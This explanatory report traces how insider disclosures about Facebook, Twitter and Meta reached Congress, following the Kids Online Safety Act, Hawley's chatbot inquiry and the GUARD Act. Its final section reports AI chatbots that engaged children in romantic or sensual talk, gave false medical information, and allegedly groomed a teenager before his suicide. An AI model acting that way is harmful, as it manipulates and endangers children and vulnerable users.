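# What happens after AI disclosures reach legislators, and why action often stalls

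## What is a disclosure, and what can a legislature do with it?

A disclosure is information about a company's conduct or technology that reaches legislators or the public through an insider or a leaked document, without the company's consent. Technology companies know much about their products that outsiders cannot observe, including internal test results and staff objections, and legislatures have come to depend on disclosures for some of it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied internal research before leaving the company and took it to the press, a federal regulator and the United States Senate. Since then, employees of AI companies have resigned publicly, signed open letters and testified. Members of Congress have responded with hearings and bills, but few of the bills have become law.

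A statement from inside a company is a disclosure only if the company did not consent to it. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026, grim warnings from industry leaders gave some members of Congress a new urgency about regulation. To the extent that those leaders spoke for their companies, their warnings were not disclosures, because the companies had chosen to share them. An engineer who describes the same risk against the employer's wishes does make a disclosure.

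### Four forms of disclosure

Sworn testimony gives a legislator a named person who must answer questions and who risks prosecution for lying. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, notes that many committees let the chair decide whether to put a witness under oath. The federal law against false statements applies to committee investigations even when a witness is not sworn in. A committee can also question a witness in a deposition, a private interview under oath that staff lawyers may conduct without a member in the room. Witnesses tend to answer more frankly in private, and staff can check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. Testimony can be one-sided, because an accused company has no right at a hearing, as it would at a trial, to cross-examine the witness or present its own evidence,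 though a committee may allow it. Testimony can also be incomplete, because an employee may know only one team's work.

Leaked documents contain the company's own words, with dates and often names, so they are harder to dismiss than one former employee's memory. A committee's lawyers can also learn from them what else to ask for, and a request for a particular study by title is much harder to evade than a request for "all relevant research". The Constitution protects members of Congress who use such papers in their official work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. But the company can reply that the leaked documents are a misleading selection. Without a witness who worked on them, a legislator may not be able to tell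 whether a worrying slide reflected settled findings or one analyst's guess.

A public resignation or an open letter usually contains less evidence. The signatories may have signed confidentiality agreements, and they mostly offer their judgment that something is wrong, made more credible by the risk they took in saying so. A legislator would use the letter mainly as a list of people to call. A committee that wants more can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. It can do this even when a witness is willing to talk, because someone under legal compulsion can more easily defend against a claim of breach of contract.

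A private report to a member or a committee can be the most detailed kind of disclosure, because the insider does not have to worry about what competitors or reporters will do with it. But the member often cannot quote it without exposing the source, and cannot use it to persuade colleagues who have not seen it. Outsiders cannot tell how many such reports reach Congress or what became of them, so any history of disclosures in practice covers only the public ones.

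The forms of disclosure seem to work better in combination. Haugen brought company documents and then testified about them, so senators had both the text and a person who could explain it.

### From receipt to subpoena

Members of Congress do not have to act on a disclosure, so the process can end with whoever first receives it, whether that is a member with other priorities or an aide who does not understand what the document means. If the member is interested, the usual next step is a letter asking the company for answers. Any member can send one, but a member acting alone cannot compel a reply.

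Committees have the power to issue subpoenas, but they generally seek voluntary compliance first. According to the Congressional Research Service, staff-level contacts and voluntary requests are the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, largely decides whether to hold a hearing and who testifies. A chair who is satisfied with the company's written answers can end the matter there.

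A committee may use compulsory powers only on subjects that its parent chamber has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a witness from an organization that published political books refused to cooperate with a committee whose charter covered "lobbying activities". The Supreme Court sided with the witness. It read the phrase to mean direct representations to Congress and found that the committee had no authority over attempts to sway public opinion. The case matters for AI because no committee's charter covers the whole subject.

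A company that receives a subpoena can negotiate, delay or refuse. If it refuses, it risks being held in contempt, which *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) describes as how Congress responds to acts that obstruct its work. A criminal case goes ahead only if the full chamber votes for it and the Justice Department then chooses to prosecute.

### From bill to law

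An inquiry may lead to a bill, but a member can also introduce one without an inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages that follow and notes that many bills do not go through them in order.

A bill is first referred to committee. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker sends it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one as primary, on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee that covers its main subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and the chair decides which ones get any attention. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda, without arguing against it or putting it to a vote.

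The decisive step in committee is the markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to report it (send it to the full chamber). Committees usually hold a hearing first but don't have to. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win the vote, so committees seldom vote bills down, and the record usually doesn't show who opposed a bill that died there.

A reported bill joins a calendar, a list of bills eligible for debate. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which of these to bring up. They can bring up a widely supported bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For most other bills, they rely on the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, to set the terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority. Under both procedures, the leaders'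 opinion of a bill matters more than the number of members who support it. In September 2026 the Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that the AI laboratories "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". The House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action, but only Johnson controlled the floor. NPR found that the leaders of both parties had responded to earlier AI proposals, including a bipartisan one, with indifference.

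The Senate's obstacle is arithmetic. A bill needs only a simple majority on the final vote, but the rules give that majority no way to end debate and get there. Senators who want to block a bill can keep debate open, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending it takes a procedure called cloture:

- Sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate.
- Two session days later the Senate votes on the motion, which needs three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 votes.
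- If the motion carries, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote.

The majority may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it. Republicans began the 119th Congress in January 2025 with 53 seats, seven short of the 60 required. Almost any AI bill therefore needs votes from both parties, though certain budget bills are exempt from the rule. The procedure also takes floor time, which gives a single senator some power. A senator can place a hold, which signals an objection to quick consideration. The majority leader must then decide whether the bill is worth several days of the Senate's calendar.

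Both chambers must then agree on identical text, and either can let a bill die by ignoring the other's version. After that the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. President Biden vetoed thirteen measures during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), and Congress overrode none.

Even after a law responding to a disclosure is signed, it may change little inside the company. An agency usually has to write rules and find staff to enforce them, Congress has to fund that work each year, and a court can strike the law down.

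### Lapsed bills, stalled bills and the base rate

Both chambers must pass a bill during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. When that Congress ends, every unfinished bill lapses, including bills that one chamber has passed. A member can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over at committee referral, possibly under a different chair. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After the deadline, only the president can still act on a bill that both chambers have passed. The last law of the 118th Congress, on a stadium site in Washington, dates from 6 January 2025, three days after that Congress ended.

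A bill or inquiry has stalled if it goes twelve months without a formal step or lapses at the end of a legislative term. A formal step is an act that leaves an official record, such as a hearing, subpoena, markup or vote. This measure is rough because it misses private drafting and negotiation, and because a bill introduced in September 2026 counts as active until the term ends in January and as stalled the next day. But anyone can check the result against the official record.

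Whether we can learn anything about disclosures from a stalled bill depends on how often bills fail in general, and nearly all of them do. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists 10,458 bills and 159 joint resolutions, which can also become law, for the first year of the 118th Congress. The 2026 *Final Résumé* lists another 5,744 bills and 193 joint resolutions for the second year, bringing the total to 16,554. The National Archives counts 34 laws from the first year (*118th Congress*) and 240 from the second. Figures for the current Congress come from USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), a nonpartisan compilation of government data.

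| | 118th Congress (complete) | 119th Congress (to 2 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced (118th: with joint resolutions) | 16,554 | 17,500 |
| Laws enacted | 274 | 149 |
| Share enacted | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Laws enacted at the same point in the term | 137 | 149 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Congress passes many of its laws late in the term. Half of the 118th's laws came after the point in the term that the 119th had reached in early December 2026. The last stages can also go quickly once leaders agree. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), a page that tracks official bill records, shows that a jobs and affordability bill passed the Senate on 19 November, the House agreed on 1 December and the president signed it on 3 December. The 119th's rate will therefore rise somewhat before January.

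Disclosures that reached the 118th and 119th Congresses came to a legislature that was passing few laws on any subject. *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, found that the current Congress had enacted 121 laws by mid-October 2026, the second fewest at that stage in four decades, after the 118th. The average since 1981 is 455 laws per term. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributed that Congress's record to budget standoffs between a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and White House, and to infighting among House Republicans.

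Most bills end in committee. In the current Congress, 87.3 percent have gone to a committee and never come out, while only 71 bills, or 0.4 percent, have lost a floor vote. Bills typically stall without a stated reason, so later observers have to guess why.

The 1.7 percent base rate is only a rough guide to a bill's chances. A few members can inflate the number of bills. One representative introduced 521 spending bills on a single day in March 2023, and none of them advanced, though leaving them out does not change the 1.7 percent. The number of laws includes symbolic measures that face little opposition, such as naming a federal building in Detroit after Rosa Parks, so a bill that would impose duties on large companies probably has worse odds than average. But the text of a failed bill sometimes becomes law inside a larger one, and a simple count of bills misses this.

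Even so, the figure helps readers avoid the common mistake of treating failed bills as proof that Congress took a disclosure less seriously than other matters. If a disclosure prompted ten bills, each with the 118th Congress's average chance of enactment and each independent of the rest, the probability that none would become law is about 85 percent.

### Results other than a law, and the question of cause

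Legislation is only one possible result of a disclosure. A federal agency can open an inquiry under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission has authority over companies that deceive consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission over listed companies that mislead investors. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and a lawsuit may reveal more than the original leak did, because a court can order the company to hand over more documents. The company may also change its product or its rules, sometimes within days, which is the quickest result and the easiest to reverse. None of these requires 60 votes in the Senate, so a disclosure can have large effects even while every related bill stalls.

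It is hard to show that a disclosure led to a law. Many bills predate the testimony that people later associate with them, and their sponsors have good reason to cite a new scandal in support. A planned bill can also be the reason for the testimony. The Congressional Research Service observes that hearings serve partly to publicize legislation to colleagues and the press. A chair who already intends to move a bill will look for a witness who helps the case, so the testimony can precede the law without causing it. Other events in the same months, such as a death, a court ruling, an election or a change of position at the White House, may also explain the law.

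Some evidence of a disclosure's influence is stronger than the order of events. A provision may address a practice that nobody outside the company knew about before the leak. A legislator who has consistently opposed a bill may switch sides and cite the disclosure as the reason, or a chair may schedule a markup of a bill that had seen no action for a year. The most useful comparison would be with similar bills on which no insider came forward. If those passed at the same rate, the testimony probably made little difference to the vote.

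## What became of the Facebook and Instagram disclosures in Congress?

Frances Haugen testified to the Senate more than five years ago, and the main bill that followed her hearing is still not law. The Senate and the House have each passed it once, but in different Congresses and in different forms. Other former employees of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) and of Twitter have testified since, and senators of both parties promised action. Part of the delay comes from a real disagreement about free speech, and part is harder to explain.

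### The Instagram studies

Haugen worked on a Facebook team that dealt with misinformation and election abuse. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research, presentations and staff discussions. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them on 13 September 2021, and her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company had misled investors. The documents covered many subjects, including a program that exempted celebrities and politicians from some of the platform's rules. Congress paid most attention to the research on how Instagram, which Facebook owns, affected teenagers.

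Company researchers had studied that question for about three years. One 2019 project combined interviews, diaries and group discussions involving about 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain with an online survey of roughly 2,500 more. In a larger survey, users in several countries reported which of a dozen problems, such as loneliness or anxiety, they had recently had, and whether Instagram had made each one better or worse.

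The most quoted results came from the researchers' summary slides:

- "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," according to a slide from 2019.
- In a 2020 presentation, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.
- Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British users and 6 percent of the American users traced the thoughts to Instagram.

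Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, published a rebuttal in late September 2021, and the company then released two of the slide decks with its own annotations. She objected that the one-in-three figure described only girls who already reported problems with body image, and that the suicide figures came to about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. She also objected that the Journal had picked out the worst result, body image. On the other eleven problems, girls who struggled with them said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company also argued that its researchers had asked teenagers for their impressions and had never tried to measure cause and effect.

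The objection about denominators is correct, though the company's own researchers wrote the slide that left out the qualification. The point about cause is also correct, because a teenager may blame an app for a feeling with other sources, or miss an effect it does have. Surveys of this kind therefore cannot settle whether Instagram harms girls in general.

The documents are much better evidence of what the company knew. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House hearing that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. By then his own staff had reported that a sizable group of girls felt worse about their bodies after using one, and the company had not published the finding. The contrast between his testimony and that finding did not depend on whether the girls were right about the cause.

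### Haugen's testimony and the senators' promises

Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on 30 September 2021, and Haugen testified to it on 5 October. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its senior Republican.

Haugen argued that the problem was how Facebook ranked posts. The system favored whatever drew reactions, and in her account this could lead a teenager from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia. She asked Congress for a specialized regulator with staff who understood such systems, for outside access to company data, and for a change to Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The change would have made companies liable for their own ranking choices, and she did not ask Congress to outlaw particular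 kinds of content.

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Zuckerberg that "Congress will be taking action." Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota called Haugen the catalyst for that action. Blumenthal compared the moment to the tobacco industry's reckoning and called on Zuckerberg to testify. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified before the subcommittee in December instead.

Zuckerberg rejected the claim that the company put profit ahead of safety, but a week before Haugen's hearing it had paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It later added other protections, such as reminders for teenagers to take a break. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) describes such safeguards as a possible response to congressional concern. No federal law required them, so companies could still withdraw them.

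### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, four months after Haugen's testimony. In July 2024, Blackburn told the Senate that the bill followed a series of hearings showing that platforms like Instagram "knew they were causing rising rates of eating disorders", and she referred to internal company documents (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024). As a sponsor, she had reasons to describe the bill's origin this way, and her claim goes further than the slides, which recorded what girls believed about the cause. Still, the case for a connection between the disclosures and the bill is strong, because the two senators who led Haugen's hearing wrote the bill and its list of harms includes the ones in the documents.

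The version the Senate eventually passed would apply to social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 are likely to use. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing their features so as to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression, compulsive use, bullying and sexual exploitation. Accounts known to belong to minors would start with the most protective settings, and parents would get tools to supervise them. The largest social platforms would have to publish a yearly report on foreseeable risks to minors, based on an independent audit.

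The Commerce Committee approved the first version 28–0 in July 2022, but it never reached the floor and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2023, and the committee approved it again that July. Over the next year, before the full Senate voted, the sponsors rewrote parts of the text and gathered support. By 25 July 2024 the bill had 70 cosponsors, ten more than the 60 votes needed to end debate.

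The Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, then gave the bill floor time. The Senate put the bill's text and a children's privacy bill into S. 2073, an unrelated measure about outdated government reports that the House had already amended and returned. Senators voted 86–1 to end debate, with only Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed, and Blumenthal obtained unanimous consent to skip the remaining hours of debate. The package passed 91–3 on 30 July.

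The House had its own version, with a duty of care that covered only companies with at least $2.5 billion in annual revenue or 150 million monthly users. A subcommittee advanced it in May 2024, but the full Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled a markup planned for 27 June and approved an amended text only in September. Speaker Mike Johnson had said after the Senate's procedural vote that he was "committed to working to find consensus in the House", Miller reported in *Child online safety law clears the US Senate*. In December a Republican leadership aide cited free speech and called the bill's solutions "very problematic", according to Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024). The House never took up the Senate's package. The last entry in LegiScan's record of the bill, *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act*, is a message dated 31 July 2024 notifying the House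 of the Senate's vote, and the bill lapsed five months later.

#### The third attempt

The sponsors tried again on 14 May 2025, introducing S. 1748. The Commerce Committee now had a Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, who had voted to end debate on the 2024 package, but it took no vote on the new bill for almost fifteen months. "We want a law," Blumenthal complained. "We don't just want speeches" (The Washington Times, 2026).

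At a rally on 12 May 2026, nearly a year after the bill was introduced, parents who blame social media for their children's deaths chanted "Mark it up, mark it up!" at Cruz. CT Mirror (2026) reported that he promised a markup but gave no firm date. The committee marked up the bill on 5 August and approved it by voice vote, with a substitute text from Blackburn. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz put the number of cosponsors at 75.

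In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version without the duty of care on 5 March 2026, as part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. The vote split along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026), and ArcaMax reported that it followed more than forty hours of failed negotiation between the two parties' staff. The committee's leaders reached a bipartisan compromise in June. On 29 June the House passed the package 267–117 under a fast-track procedure, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported. That was eleven votes more than two-thirds of those voting.

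Each chamber has therefore approved a bill called the Kids Online Safety Act, but the texts differed and the votes came in different Congresses. Blackburn said at the August markup that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. OurCongress' *Kids Online Safety Act* lists the committee's order to report the Senate bill to the full chamber as the bill's latest official action. On 5 November, soon after reaching a settlement with Meta, 45 attorneys general from states and territories were still asking Congress to pass the bill, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026). If the chambers do not agree on a single text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the bill a fourth time.

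### Free speech, privacy and the duty of care

Most of the argument is about whether the government can regulate a platform's design without regulating what people say on it. Blumenthal argues that the bill is "content neutral" because the duty applies to features, such as endless scrolling and automatic recommendations. Paul disagreed in the Congressional Record. He doubted that any lawmaker would consider endless scrolling harmful if a site used it to promote Shakespeare or algebra problems, and concluded that "it is content, not design, that this bill will regulate."

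Paul's example works for some of the listed harms but not others. A feature that keeps a 13-year-old awake until three in the morning is a problem whatever is on the screen, and a platform can reduce it with a time limit. But to judge whether its recommendations contribute to an eating disorder, a platform has to look at what it recommends, and a cautious company might then hide a recovering patient's story along with posts that promote starvation. The sponsors' text addresses part of this concern by not requiring platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, but it offers no such protection for material that platforms recommend to them.

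Vague wording makes the problem worse. Paul noted that the bill took its definition of mental health disorders from a psychiatric manual that can change without a vote in Congress. He also listed subjects that make teenagers anxious, from climate change to war, and asked whether companies would have to suppress content about those subjects.

Two of his other claims do not match the Congressional Research Service's description of the bill. He called a proposed Kids Online Safety Council the "speech police", but its role would be advisory. He also warned that state attorneys general would sue platforms over controversial content, but only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the bill's duty of care.

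That limit on the attorneys general was a concession to LGBTQ groups, which had feared that officials in conservative states would use the duty to remove material about gender and sexuality. In February 2024 the sponsors took enforcement of that provision away from the states and tied the duty more closely to design features, and several of the groups dropped their opposition. The American Civil Liberties Union still opposed the bill and brought more than 300 high school students to the Capitol to lobby against it. The anti-abortion group Students for Life Action also opposed the bill because the group expected a hostile administration to act against its messages.

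Leaving enforcement to one federal agency created a new problem, because control of the agency changes with the presidency. Senator Markey, who had promised Haugen action, warned in *Markey statement on Commerce Committee markup of KOSA* (2026) that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ young people, and said that the agency under President Trump was already targeting transgender children. He offered to keep working with the sponsors. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, also said in The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* that one administration's idea of reasonable care may differ from the next one's.

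The privacy objection would remain even if the duty of care were removed from the bill. A platform that must treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, and critics expect it to demand identity documents or face scans from everyone. The bill's supporters reply that it does not require age verification. A platform could also avoid checking ages by giving all users the protective settings, which the Congressional Research Service mentions as one possible response.

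But the more a company can be punished for what it should have known about a user's age, the more reason it has to check. Joe Mullin made this argument against the House package on Techdirt in June 2026, although the package has no duty of care. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, would rather have Congress limit the data companies collect, either for all users or for children first.

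Negotiators have settled two other disputes. The House dropped language that would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. It also stopped insisting on actual knowledge of a user's age and agreed that platforms should be responsible for what they ought to know. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, thinks these moves show that the chambers can also resolve their dispute over the duty of care. But the new knowledge standard increases the pressure on platforms to verify ages, which privacy groups oppose.

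These objections probably account for most of the year's delay between the committee's approval in July 2023 and the Senate vote, since the sponsors used that time to change the text in response to critics. House leaders also gave them as the reason for not holding a vote in December 2024. Johnson said he worried that the bill might "open the door for violations of free speech", and groups with no commercial stake in the outcome shared that concern. He may have had other reasons, and the companies were lobbying against the bill at the same time. He could still have allowed a vote, since members with the same worry could have voted no or offered amendments.

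The free-speech dispute does not easily explain the bill's fifteen months in the Senate committee. Cruz, the chair, supported the bill, and no senator asked for a recorded vote against it at the markup. He has not given a public reason for the wait. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House and Blackburn were discussing a deal in which the White House would back her bill in return for limits on state AI laws, and that the talks were going badly. Such bargaining can delay a bill even when few senators oppose it.

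The Senate's calendar now matters as much as the bill's text. In August, Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, told The Record that Majority Leader John Thune might prefer not to spend scarce floor time on ending debate.

### The witnesses after Haugen

After Haugen, former employees Peiter Zatko, Arturo Béjar, Sarah Wynn-Williams, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified between 2022 and 2025 before the Senate Judiciary Committee or one of its subcommittees. The Commerce Committee had jurisdiction over the Kids Online Safety Act, so the senators who heard this testimony could publicize the bill but not mark it up.

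| Witness and date | Main claim | Action promised or sought | Formal step that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, October 2021 | Facebook knew of harm to teenagers and hid it | A law to protect children; testimony from Zuckerberg | Mosseri testified in December 2021; senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022 |
| Peiter Zatko, September 2022 | Twitter's security was poor and it misled regulators | A new technology regulator | Senators introduced a bill in July 2023, which lapsed without a committee vote |
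| Arturo Béjar, November 2023 | Instagram's leaders ignored data on harassment of teenagers | A vote on the Kids Online Safety Act | Five chief executives testified in January 2024; the Senate passed the bill in July |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, April 2025 | Facebook offered China's government censorship tools and access to data | Testimony from Zuckerberg | A subcommittee had requested documents from Meta eight days earlier |
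| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, September 2025 | Meta suppressed research on children in virtual reality | Passage of the Kids Online Safety Act | The Commerce Committee approved the bill in August 2026 |

Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. He told the full Judiciary Committee that about half the staff could access users' personal data, that the company did not know what data it held, and that foreign agents had worked there. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance.

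At the hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said he was working with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on a new regulator for technology companies. Ten months later they introduced a bill to create one, but it did not advance. Zatko's strongest allegation was that Twitter had violated a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over data security. The commission could pursue this without a new law, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the government ignored him.

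Béjar's evidence addressed one of the company's complaints about Haugen's slides. He had been an engineering director at Facebook and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. He and his colleagues designed a survey that asked about specific events in the previous seven days, and about 238,000 users took it. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in that week. Asking about a recent event leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether an app makes someone feel worse, though it still relies on self-reports.

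Béjar had sent the survey results to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions and its own counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things. They do, and Béjar's complaint was that the counts leave out many unwanted messages because those messages break no rule.

The committee approved the bill in July 2023, four months before his testimony, so the testimony cannot have caused that approval. It may have helped the bill reach the floor. In January 2024 the Judiciary Committee questioned Zuckerberg and four other chief executives, and Zuckerberg turned to the families in the room and apologized. The sponsors released their revised text two weeks later, but they had been negotiating the changes for months, so the hearings may have affected only the timing.

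Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir in March 2025. Meta won an emergency arbitration order that barred her from promoting it, but she still testified on 9 April. She told a subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that the company had briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence and built censorship tools, hoping to enter the Chinese market. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality" and noted that it does not operate its services in China. Her main allegations had little to do with children, so the Kids Online Safety Act would not have addressed them, and no bill that would have was close to a vote in the Senate.

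Sattizahn and Savage had both studied Meta's virtual reality products. They told a subcommittee chaired by Blackburn on 9 September 2025 that the company's lawyers had screened, changed or blocked research on the safety of children who used its headsets. Sattizahn said that after a teenager told researchers in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, managers ordered the recording of the interview deleted. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

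The two researchers say the legal screening grew stricter after Haugen's leak. If they are right, her disclosure did harm that a list of bills would not show, because the company learned to produce fewer documents of the kind she had copied, and the next insider will have less to bring. The independent audits in the Senate's 2024 text would address this, because an outside auditor would examine the risks whether or not the company had chosen to study them.

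## What did the leak of Meta's chatbot rules lead to?

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say, including to children. Meta had deleted some of the passages before the report came out. A senator opened an investigation the day after the report. Within nine months a Senate committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject, but the bill is still not law.

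### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was about 200 pages long. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, it circulated among the staff who built and trained Meta's assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It classified possible answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with the caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily desirable. One section allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with users who described themselves as children. Other sections let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist.

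Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. It also called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Dawn (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the fact that three departments had approved the text, which in practice made it company policy.

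The first correction was also hard for outsiders to check. On 19 August, a group of senators wrote to Meta that it was unclear what the revisions covered (Senator Schatz's office, 2025). Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. No federal law required any of these changes, as was also the case with the Instagram changes of 2021.

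### Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. On 15 August he told Zuckerberg that it would investigate whether Meta's chatbots enabled criminal harm to children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, set a deadline of 19 September for five sets of records:

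- every draft and version of the standards
- a list of the products they governed, with the guides for enforcing them
- safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned minors
- what Meta had told users, regulators and Congress about protections for minors
- records showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why

Hawley made a much more precise request than a committee usually can at the start of an inquiry, because he knew the document's title and roughly what was in it. Meta could not plausibly claim not to understand what he wanted.

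The subcommittee held its hearing on 16 September. Zuckerberg declined to testify, and no current or former Meta employee took his place. The main witnesses were three parents. One, Megan Garcia, testified that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, Sewell Setzer, in the months before he died by suicide (K-12 Dive). He had used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. The other two cases involved Character.AI and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The hearing therefore gave the problem identifiable victims, but Meta's leaked rules did not govern the chatbots they had used. The death that the press tied most closely to a Meta chatbot that August was that of a retired man, who died while traveling to New York to meet a chatbot that had invited him.

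Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) records that Hawley wanted victims to be able to sue, while Senator Richard Blumenthal called for testing before release and suggested that the law treat AI as a product. He also considered adding chatbot protections to the Kids Online Safety Act.

Two days later, Senator Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. In his second request to Meta, *Hawley Letter to Meta* (2025), he asked thirteen questions and requested all related documents by 17 October. He asked whether anyone had suppressed or delayed research on children, and how many hours minors spent with the chatbots at night. He also asked about new users who entered a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within the hour, which would suggest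 that Meta could tell when children were lying about their age.

It is only partly clear what Meta handed over. Meta missed the first deadline, but told Business Insider in late September that it had since delivered an initial set of documents and would send more. In March 2026 the chairs of the Judiciary Committee and two of its subcommittees complained that Meta had "failed to fully and completely" answer their requests. But the five earlier letters listed in Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026), on subjects such as whistleblowers, virtual reality and China, did not include either of Hawley's chatbot letters. Meta may have satisfied him on chatbots, or he may have been pursuing those requests separately. The three chairs also attached a list of document titles that whistleblowers had given them, so that Meta could search for the files by name.

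Hawley appears to have relied on letters and issued no subpoena, and the subcommittee appears to have published no findings. If so, the public still does not know what he set out to learn, such as who approved the passage on children and how long it was in force.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. It would ban companies from offering AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or emotional relationships) to anyone under 18. Companies would have to verify the ages of all chatbot users, and every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human and has no professional license. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes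 Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which includes both sponsors. This gave it an advantage over the Kids Online Safety Act, because the committee that heard the parents could also vote on the bill. The bill's criminal penalties probably helped get it referred to Judiciary.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Introduced in the Senate and referred to the Judiciary Committee |
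| 30 April 2026 | Committee approves an amended text, 22–0; members introduce a companion bill in the House |
| 11 May 2026 | Placed on the Senate calendar |
| 3 January 2027 | Lapses if both chambers have not passed it |

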